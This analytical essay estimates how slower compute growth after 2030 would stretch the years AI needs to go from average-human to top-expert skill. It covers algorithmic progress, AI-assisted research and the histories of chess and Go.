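If compute growth slows from 4.5-fold to two-fold a year, each remaining order of magnitude of compute takes 1.8 years longer. The delay per order of magnitude is 3.7 years if growth slows to 1.55-fold and 5.3 years if it slows to 1.4-fold.

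The crossing starts when AI matches the average human and ends when it matches the top expert. If AI has yet to match the average human when compute growth slows, the slowdown both delays the start of the crossing and lengthens it. The table shows these two effects separately for a width of 2, assuming growth drops suddenly from 4.5-fold to two-fold at the end of 2030.

| When AI would have matched the average human without a slowdown | Delay in matching the average human (years) | Crossing time (years) | Delay in matching the top expert (years) |
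|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 0 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| End of 2030 | 0 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| End of 2032 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| End of 2035 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.4 |

The slowdown lengthens the crossing by at most 3.6 years, however late the skill enters the human range, but the delay before the crossing starts has no upper limit. For the skill in the last row, AI matches the top expert 9.4 years later than it would without the slowdown. People who worked at that skill would have almost six more years before AI matched the average person, and AI would then take 6.6 years instead of 3.1 to match the top expert.

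Whitfill and colleagues find the same pattern in time horizons. They started from press reports of OpenAI's projected compute spending. After adjusting for falling compute prices, they projected that the company's compute would keep growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slow. They assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. At 50% success, the slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by about two years and a one-month horizon by four, from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, it would delay the one-month horizon by seven years. The delay is longer because models reach any given horizon later at 80% success than at 50%, so more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period.

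The dates are now too late because they assume that horizons keep doubling every seven months. At the end of 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the recent doubling time at about four months. With faster progress, more milestones would come before the slowdown, but the rest would still be delayed in the same order.

Delays grow further if each order of magnitude of compute brings less improvement than the last. Whitfill and colleagues looked for this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods are nearly the same. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but flattened somewhat at the top. Part of the flattening may come from Meta training Llama models of every size on the same text. Correcting for this improved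 the straight-line fit, though a curve still fitted slightly better. Using the curve raised the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

Two model families are weak evidence for such a large change. But a similar change could happen within the human range if the last steps to the top expert take more compute than the first steps beyond the average person. Suppose AI is halfway through the range, as measured by skill, when compute growth falls from 4.5-fold to two-fold a year. If each half takes one order of magnitude of compute, the whole crossing takes 4.9 years. If the first half takes 0.5 orders and the second takes 1.5, the crossing takes 5.7 years, even though the range is still two orders of magnitude wide.

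### Which input matters most

The baseline for the comparison below assumes a width of 2, a drop to two-fold growth, and a crossing that begins just as growth slows. Under these assumptions, the crossing takes 6.6 years. Each row changes only one input. The upper growth rate of 2.5 is the recent growth in the computing power of AI chips sold.

| Input | Range | Crossing time (years) |
|---|---|---|
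| Width | 1 to 3 orders of magnitude | 3.3 to 10.0 |
| Final growth factor | 2.5 to 1.4 | 5.0 to 13.7 |
| When growth slows | 3 years into the crossing, or at its start | 3.1 to 6.6 |

The final growth rate changes the crossing time by the most years, but only because it could fall as low as 1.4-fold a year. If it stays above 1.6-fold, the crossing takes between 5.0 and 9.8 years, and the width of the human skill range matters more. The date of the slowdown has the least effect on how long a crossing takes, but it has a much larger effect on when AI reaches expert level at skills that are still far off, because each year of 4.5-fold growth replaced by two-fold growth adds a delay of 1.2 years.

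The width is also more uncertain than the range in the table suggests. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* gives a guess of about 50 IQ points per order of magnitude of effective compute, with a range of 25 to 100, which by itself makes the width uncertain by a factor of four.

New methods can also change the width of the human range, measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. Training compute has grown about five-fold a year since 2020, so each order of magnitude seems to have brought about 2.3 times as much progress with reasoning as without it. If another change of that size came just as compute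 growth fell from five-fold to two-fold a year, crossing times would not lengthen.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also found that other assumptions can outweigh compute growth. In its central case, an AI that could outperform a leading company's entire coding staff arrived in December 2031, five years later than in the forecasters' previous model. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years, and a smaller speedup from AI's help with AI research accounted for about two. One of the forecasters also tried a steady exponential trend in time horizons instead of an accelerating one, and this change alone delayed the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. A slowdown in compute growth has little time to affect a milestone due around 2031. For a skill whose human range AI wouldn't have begun to cross until 2035, the slowdown alone could add more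 than nine years.

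## Whether algorithmic progress would slow down too

If compute growth falls from 4.5-fold to two-fold a year and algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, AI would take 2.17 times as long to cross the human skill range. If algorithms instead keep improving three-fold a year, it would take about 1.45 times as long.

The lower figure comes from adding the two sources of progress together. Let a be the yearly gain from better algorithms, in orders of magnitude. Effective compute then grows by log10(g) + a each year, so

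**stretch factor = (log10(g fast) + a fast) / (log10(g slow) + a slow)**

If algorithmic progress stays at three-fold a year (0.48 orders of magnitude), effective compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year before the slowdown (1.13 orders) and 2 × 3 = 6-fold a year afterwards (0.78 orders). Covering the same range of effective compute then takes 1.13 / 0.78 = 1.45 times as long. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute growth, it falls to about 1.7-fold a year.

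The table applies both assumptions to a skill with a raw width of 2, which takes 3.1 years to cross at the fast rate.

| Compute growth falls to | Stretch, algorithms unaffected | Stretch, algorithms slow in proportion | Crossing times (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 | 2.17 | 4.4 or 6.6 |
| 1.55 | 1.69 | 3.43 | 5.2 or 10.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.81 | 4.47 | 5.6 or 13.7 |

The more compute growth slows, the more it matters whether algorithmic progress slows too. If compute grows 1.4-fold a year, the estimates with and without an algorithmic slowdown differ by eight years. The rate of algorithmic progress matters less than whether it slows. With compute growing two-fold a year, if algorithms improved six-fold a year regardless of compute, as Ho and colleagues' benchmark study implies, crossing the human range would take 1.33 times as long as without the compute slowdown. If algorithms improved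 only two-fold a year, it would take 1.58 times as long.

### Why halving compute growth might halve progress

Researchers find better algorithms partly by training models to test their ideas, and those experiments need chips. Whitfill and colleagues include this dependence in their model of time horizons, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR.

They begin with the time horizon Y as a function of effective compute:

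Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. The second equation, a standard one in the economics of growth, describes how A improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments speed up discovery. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement is to find as algorithms get better.

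Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress accelerates, which makes A^β grow faster too. The process settles when both grow at the same rate, and from then on

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

A company needs more and more compute for experiments to keep its algorithms improving at a constant rate. If it stopped adding chips, algorithmic progress would gradually fade.

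The last step assumes that experiments and training runs each take a constant share of research compute, so both grow at the same rate. This gives

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if γ is constant. The coefficient on compute growth is then constant too, so halving compute growth (in orders of magnitude a year) halves the growth of time horizons.

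The result depends mostly on the second equation, which leaves out researchers, human or AI, on the assumption that a shortage of compute limits progress more than a shortage of ideas does. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips.

### What the Llama and Qwen models can test

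If γ is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log compute should be a straight line for models that share the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with 30 data points from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

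After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. Llama models of different sizes were trained on the same text, which made the smaller ones use their compute less efficiently than the largest. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. This raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%. The resulting γ is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

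That is decent support for the first equation, but it provides almost no evidence about the second. Models in one family share the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether algorithms improve more slowly when compute does. The paper notes that its results fit any model with a constant γ. Those straight lines are as consistent with a stretch of 1.45 as with one of 2.17.

Combined with the growth of time horizons and training compute, the slope implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3-fold rate used above. The 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

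Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers' labor helps produce ideas. They gave labor two thirds of the weight and compute one third, but halving compute growth still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. Labor has such a small effect because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the same inputs imply that 66% of the growth in effective compute comes directly from larger training runs, 21% from experiments, and 13% from researchers. In this version, if compute growth fell to two-fold a year, the stretch would be about 1.9. If hiring slowed in the same proportion as compute, which is plausible because the same investors pay for both, the stretch would return to 2.17.

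The curved version of the model, in which γ falls as compute grows, has an R-squared of 0.972. It predicts longer delays because harder tasks need more compute than in the straight-line version, and more of that compute has to come from the years of slower compute growth.

### Time horizons in 2026

The paper's forecasts, such as a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, started from a seven-month doubling time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On tasks with checkable answers, public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours and would take nine or ten months at the current pace. AI would then reach the one-month horizon around September 2027, well before most forecasts expect compute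 growth to slow.

Research compute would now have to be growing about ten-fold a year to explain the faster doubling of time horizons. According to Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate through 2025. If that relationship still held, compute growth would have risen as much as time-horizon growth, which went from 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months) to ten-fold (doubling every 3.6 months).

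Nothing suggests that training compute is growing ten-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the share used for research fell. World AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. A single company's training runs could have grown faster than its total compute for a while, but the gap between four-fold and ten-fold is large. Most of the acceleration must have come from something other than compute growth.

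The timing suggests that reasoning models caused the acceleration at first. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Progress was therefore speeding up before AI could have contributed much to AI research. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since the first reasoning models may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which works best in mathematics and programming.

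The gain from reasoning training could be temporary. *Slowdown After 2028* discusses an experiment that compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given more attempts, somewhere between 8 and 400 depending on the benchmark. This suggested that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The further acceleration in 2026 makes that interpretation look too pessimistic, though it doesn't show how long the gains will last.

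Part of the trend might come from the way METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But horizons had already reached about an hour by March 2025, so this easy stretch can't explain the acceleration since then. It probably made earlier progress look faster than it was, which weakens the evidence for steady growth that the model depends on.

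Progress on everyday work also looks slower than progress on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal task length also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated.

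The paper's rule could still hold with a different constant. If reasoning training made each order of magnitude of compute yield more progress, slower compute growth would slow progress by the same proportion as before, but from a faster starting point. If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to two-fold, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 to 7.8 months, close to the old trend. At the other extreme, all the extra speed might come from algorithms that don't depend on compute growth. With γ at 0.45, the doubling time would then rise only to 4.3 months.

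### How soon algorithms would slow

The effect on a crossing also depends on how long algorithmic progress keeps its old pace after compute growth falls. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay in their forecasts because in their model half the adjustment takes only months when compute is growing fast, and slightly longer during a slowdown. The commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* who expected progress to lag behind compute guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if AI companies stopped adding both compute and staff. One reason is that companies would learn to use their existing people and chips better once they weren't expanding.

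The same model can produce either answer, depending on λ. When experimental compute stops growing, each improvement still makes the next one harder, but more experiments no longer compensate. Algorithmic progress then halves after

1 / (λ × ln g) years,

where g is the earlier growth factor of compute. With g = 4.5 and λ = 1, this takes eight months. A λ of 1 means that doubling the number of experiments immediately doubles the pace of discovery. With λ = 1/3, doubling the experiments speeds up discovery by only 26%, and the halving takes two years. A three-year halving time requires a λ of about 0.22.

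A low λ seems more plausible, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and many experiments running at once will partly duplicate one another. The long-run result doesn't depend on whether λ is low, because it uses only the ratio of λ to β.

The next table shows how the delay affects a crossing with a raw width of 2 that begins just as compute growth falls to two-fold. Algorithmic progress starts at three-fold a year and eventually slows in proportion to compute growth, except in the last row.

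| Response of algorithmic progress | Crossing time (years) |
|---|---|
| Slows immediately | 6.6 |
| λ = 1 | 6.2 |
| λ = 1/3 | 5.5 |
| λ = 0.22 | 5.3 |
| Never slows | 4.4 |

Even the longest delay removes only about 60% of the difference between the first and last rows. The delay shortens crossings that are under way when compute growth slows, or that begin soon after. By the late 2030s algorithmic progress would have slowed too, and a new crossing would again take close to 6.6 years.

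### AI researchers as an offset

AI could prevent this slowdown by doing more of the research. Algorithmic progress would have to rise from three-fold to 6.75-fold a year, or 1.74 times as many orders of magnitude a year, to cancel the fall in compute growth from 4.5-fold to two-fold.

AI may already be providing a speedup of that size. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80%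 of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The table shows the effect of such a speedup if it lasted through a compute slowdown. Stretch factors are relative to the crossing time at the old pace of 4.5-fold compute growth and three-fold algorithmic progress. The years are for a skill that took 3.1 years to cross at that pace.

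| Speedup from AI | Algorithms unaffected by slower compute | All progress slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 (4.4 years) | 2.17 (6.6 years) |
| 1.4 times | 0.92 (2.8 years) | 1.55 (4.7 years) |
| 1.7 times | 0.72 (2.2 years) | 1.28 (3.9 years) |

With a 1.7-fold speedup, the crossing would take at most 28% longer than at the old pace, even if everything else slows with compute. But progress in the last column would still be less than half as fast as in 2026.

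The offset could be even larger if the speedup keeps growing. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without it. In August, the most optimistic of them had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. On either view, AI would be running AI research about three years before compute growth is likely to slow, and it could finish crossing the human range at many skills in those three years.

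METR's finding also counts against the simplest version of the compute model, whose equation contains only experimental compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that labor accelerated while compute growth didn't, and progress still roughly doubled. If compute were the only constraint on research, more labor should have made little difference, so the version with labor is the better guide.

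The size of the speedup is much less certain than its existence. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the acceleration is real but grants that public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, so the case for continuing acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

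### Whether compute would hold the AI researchers back

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overstates AI's contribution to the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips also speed up progress. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace with labor alone would take 3.5 times as much labor, but if compute grows along with labor, doubling both is enough. Accounting for the added compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

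This would make the speedup more vulnerable to a compute slowdown, because AI's own contribution would be closer to 1.4-fold than 1.7-fold and the rest would depend on compute, which is about to become scarce. Davidson instead assumes that compute growth didn't accelerate. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell who is right about Anthropic.

In the labor version of the model from Whitfill and colleagues, compute growth falls from 4.5-fold to two-fold a year. To keep effective compute growing at its old rate, AI would then have to raise the growth of research labor from 1.6-fold to about 8.5-fold a year. A single ten-fold increase in research labor would make up for only about 1.4 years of lost growth, because new ideas keep getting harder to find.

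AI labor could conceivably grow that fast, since it increases with both the number of copies running and the quality of each copy. But the copies also need chips. If their number doubled each year along with compute, more efficient and more capable models would have to supply the remaining factor of more than four each year. A company could run more copies by using chips meant for experiments, but then the AI researchers could test fewer of their ideas.

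Faster coding alone wouldn't be enough to keep algorithmic progress from slowing. In a July note, METR (2026) showed that a reported eight-fold rise in code output could reflect very different gains in research. In one case, AI makes coding at least 23 times faster, but output rises only eight-fold because researchers run into other bottlenecks and spend more of their time on those. In another, AI speeds up coding much less, but each additional piece of code is worth more.

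Direct tests of AI's ability to invent training methods have been disappointing so far. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a way to improve another model after its main training. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent method, new to both models, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

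Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous count, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and most of that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which is wasteful when experimental compute is scarce. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorized the human method and still didn't match it, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

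This was a single research problem, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. The result is compatible with METR's, because AI can double a company's pace by writing code and running experiments for human researchers without being able to replace them. But a company needs more judgment when it can run fewer experiments, and AI's judgment is still weak. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

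Even excellent judgment might not help if the best new methods show their value only in large training runs. Davidson considers this possible, though METR found no bottleneck ahead, which is some evidence against it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past gain to two changes of this kind. If future progress is similar, AI researchers could find many more ideas after 2030 but still need larger clusters to benefit from them. The stretch factor would then stay close to 2.17.

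## Chess and Go, where computing power grew more slowly

Chess and Go programs took decades to get from beginner level to beating the world's best players. Their computing power grew far more slowly than AI training compute has since 2020, so their history is a check on the crossing-time formula at growth rates like those expected after 2030.

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76% of the available points, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner has a rating of about 800, the average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. The highest rating a human has reached is 2,882.

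### Four decades of chess

| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program, on an IBM mainframe | 800 |
| 1980 | The best programs of the time | 2,000 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer | 2,900 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 |
| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | 3,547 |
| 2026 | Stockfish | 3,652 |

Alex Bernstein's program was the first that could play a full game of chess. Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that early programmers tried to imitate human thinking, but in the late 1970s the program Chess 4.5 showed that fast hardware might work better. Deep Blue took this approach furthest, examining 200 million positions a second, and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997.

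One match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player, so AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when Rybka's rating passed Kasparov's 2,851. Going from beginner to champion took 40 years if the crossing ended with Deep Blue's win, or 49 if it ended with Rybka. The early ratings are unreliable, because the 800 for 1957 comes from a book that gives no source and Deep Blue's 2,900 is little more than a guess based on its narrow win.

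The formula's crossing time starts at the average human. If ratings rose steadily between 1957 and 1980, programs reached 1,500 around 1970. From there, they took about 27 years to defeat Kasparov and 36 to reach Rybka's level. But 1,500 is the average for chess players. Most people hardly play, so the average human is probably closer to a beginner, and the longer times may be fairer.

### What the formula predicts

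*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects ratings and computing speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. Computing power grew 1.38-fold a year over the whole period, but faster before 1997. The paper's fitted trend starts at about three positions a second in 1957. Reaching Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second 40 years later requires growth of 1.57-fold, or 0.20 orders of magnitude, a year. That is almost the same as the long-run estimate of 1.55-fold a year for AI compute if budgets rise slowly.

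From the average player to Kasparov is 2,851 − 1,500 = 1,351 points. The formula gives

width = 1,351 / 242 = 5.6 orders of magnitude

crossing time = 5.6 / 0.197 = 28 years

Chess programs actually took about 27 years to reach Deep Blue's level. If the range starts at a beginner instead, it spans 8.5 orders of magnitude, and the predicted time to cross it is 43 years, compared with an actual 40.

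This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 242 points come from the same history that the formula is supposed to predict. Experiments that change only a program's speed are a better test. In the 1970s, the designer of a chess machine called Belle played versions of it against each other. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. An extra level takes about six times the speed, so a tenfold speedup added about 257 points in that range. The gains were smaller above 2,000. Deep Blue's team used a similar rule of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed when planning its hardware.

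The table gives the width of the 1,351-point gap according to several kinds of evidence, and the time to cross it at 1.57-fold growth.

| Evidence | Points per tenfold compute | Width (orders) | Predicted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue team's rule | 200 | 6.8 | 34 |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 | 5.6 | 28 |
| Belle, below 2,000 | 257 | 5.3 | 27 |
| Learned play in Hex | 400 | 3.4 | 17 |
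| Stockfish 8, from 1,903 to 2,802 | 750 | 1.8 | 9 |

The predictions based on programs of the time are close to what happened. They also suggest that chess programs would have crossed the human range slowly even if compute had grown much faster. Crossing a range 5.6 orders of magnitude wide would have taken 8.5 years at 4.5-fold annual growth and 18.5 years at two-fold annual growth. The ranges used for AI training are much narrower, at 1 to 3 orders of magnitude.

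The last row shows that the width depends on the program as well as the game. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment that repeatedly halved the computing available to Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. Going from 1,903 to 2,802 points took only 16 times as much computing, while going from 2,802 to 3,302 took another 256 times as much. A modern program crosses most of the human range on very little compute and gets much smaller gains above it. The table applies the steep gains to the whole gap, which involves some extrapolation because the experiment did not go below 1,903 points.

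### Compute during play and compute for training

Most of these measurements are of compute during play. A classical chess program doesn't learn from examples. Its programmers write rules for judging a position, and the computer searches through possible moves. Its compute is measured as a speed rather than as a training total, so the chess crossing is only an analogy for crossings by trained models.

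*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports on programs that taught themselves Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, using the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of their games. That is an advantage of about 120 Elo points, which implies about 400 points for a tenfold increase in compute. Extra compute during play could also replace training compute at a predictable rate. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) finds the same kind of relationship in Connect Four and Pentago, where ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.

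So the same form of calculation works for trained programs, at least in games. But we can't use the Hex figure to estimate how wide the human range in chess is for a trained program, because a point of Elo may be harder to gain in one game than in another.

With the right method and plenty of compute, a program can cross the human skill range in chess very quickly. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a program that started from random play reached a rating of 3,251 after 2.5 days of training on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Its rating comes from games against Stockfish, so it isn't directly comparable with human ratings. The program relied heavily on search and was rated only 1,658 without it. The decades that chess originally took included time spent finding good methods as well as waiting for faster computers.

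### How much came from better programs

Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. Because programs and computers improved over the same years, these figures credit hardware with some of the gains from better programming. When they looked instead at changes from one data point to the next, a tenfold increase in computing power was worth only 93 rating points in chess and explained just 3% of the variation. In Go it was still worth 209 points. They note that this test is demanding, since programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware.

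Grace estimates that hardware accounts for roughly half of the progress in both chess and Go, though the chess evidence is noisy. A separate calculation for chess gives a similar answer. According to Grace (2015), *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 points to a chess program's rating. Computing power grew by about 5.3 orders of magnitude in the 27 years before Kasparov's defeat, which at that rate would add 530 to 1,060 points, or 40 to 80% of the gap between the average player and Kasparov. If hardware had improved at the same pace but programs had not improved, crossing that gap would have taken 34 to 69 years.

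The cleanest comparison of hardware and software gains covers only 2013 to 2021, well after chess engines had crossed the human skill range. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13. A good desktop processor became eight times faster in those years, but the old version needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one. Better hardware accounted for 30 to 50% of the improvement, depending on the rating list, and better software for the rest.

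The eight-fold hardware gain is 0.9 orders of magnitude and the 32-fold software gain is 1.5, so hardware accounted for 37% of the growth in effective compute. The corresponding estimate for language models is about 47%. The chess figure is close enough to make that estimate more believable, though an eight-year test of one chess program can't confirm it.

Better software can also let AI cross the human range years earlier. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, three years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. The experiment suggests that better programs were worth two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

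Even so, no experiment can exactly separate the contributions of hardware and software, because some software improvements consist of learning to use bigger computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* gives a hypothetical example in which a new program needs 1% of the old hardware to beat an old program, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. The software improvement is then equivalent to a 100-fold increase in hardware by the first test and a 10,000-fold increase by the second. Hardware and software both improved throughout the chess record, so it can't show whether software would have improved more slowly if hardware had.

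### Go before AlphaGo

According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), Go programs first appeared in 1968 and had passed human beginners by 1987. They reached the top human level in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's highest-ranked player. Progressing from beginner to top human level took over 30 years.

For most of that time progress was slow and fairly steady, at about one stone a year. Each extra stone that a weaker player gets at the start of a game makes up for a difference of about one amateur grade. At the end of 1997, three strong young Taiwanese players each gave Handtalk, the leading program, an 11-stone handicap, and it won two of the three games. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* translates this into a rating of about 6 kyu, six grades below the lowest expert (dan) grade.

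Thompson and colleagues estimate that the computing power used by Go programs has grown 1.95-fold a year since 1990, and that each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 rating points. This growth was faster than in chess, but Go programs still took more than 30 years to cross the human skill range. One reason is that Go has far more possible moves. After each player has moved once, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in about 130,000, so searching a little further ahead takes much more computing in Go.

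From about 2000 to 2006, extra processing power did little to strengthen Go programs because programmers had no good way to use it. At the average growth rate, compute would have increased 55-fold in those six years. More computing power helped again after a new search method was introduced in 2006, which concentrated on the most promising moves and could spread its work over many processors. In tests on later programs, a six-fold speedup added around 260 points in the middle of the range, but much less at the top.

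The formula assumes that each order of magnitude of compute brings AI a similar distance closer to the expert, so it cannot represent the six years in Go when more compute brought almost no progress. If compute grows slowly and researchers also lack a suitable method, AI could take longer to cross the human range than the formula predicts.

### AlphaGo's jump in compute

AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks that had learned to pick good moves and judge positions. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, and that experts had expected grandmaster-level play to take at least another ten years.

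Computing power had also jumped. At a computer Go event in November 2014, programs ran on laptops with two processor cores. Eleven months later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. Counting only the ordinary processors, and treating each as one core, AlphaGo had about 600 times as many cores as one of those laptops. At the usual growth of 1.95 times per year, that increase would have taken 9.6 years.

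The experts' forecast thus looks reasonable for the budgets they were used to, but DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, could spend far more. Comparing its hardware with laptops exaggerates the jump in computing, however, because some teams had used much bigger machines, such as the supercomputers that ran the program MoGo as early as 2008. More computing also explains only part of the gain. At 246 points per tenfold increase, 600 times the computing is worth about 680 points, and neural networks were a major improvement in their own right.

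Chess had a similar jump. The cost of the hardware used for chess peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, and programs on ordinary computers took until the mid-2000s to reach the same level. In both games, a large company's system beat the best human player years before the usual growth in computing would have allowed it. Similarly, even if total AI compute grows slowly after 2030, a developer could cross the human range sooner in one valuable skill by moving compute to it from other uses.

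### Faster crossings

Chess and Go are only two cases, and both are board games that programs play by searching through moves. Progress was also slow in other games. AI Impacts estimates that AI took about forty years to go from respectable amateur to world-class play in checkers, and Grace puts backgammon at about two decades. In StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies, AI Impacts (2020) finds that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level.

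AI crossed the human range on ImageNet much faster, in three years. This may be partly because the range was narrower. The top human performer had only practised sorting photographs, while a chess champion has spent a lifetime on the game. Researchers had also recently switched to neural networks running on graphics chips, which gave them a large one-time gain in usable compute.

On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of the weaker champions to beating Ken Jennings, one of the show's most successful players, in 2011. That covers only the top part of the human range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range would have taken at least a decade.

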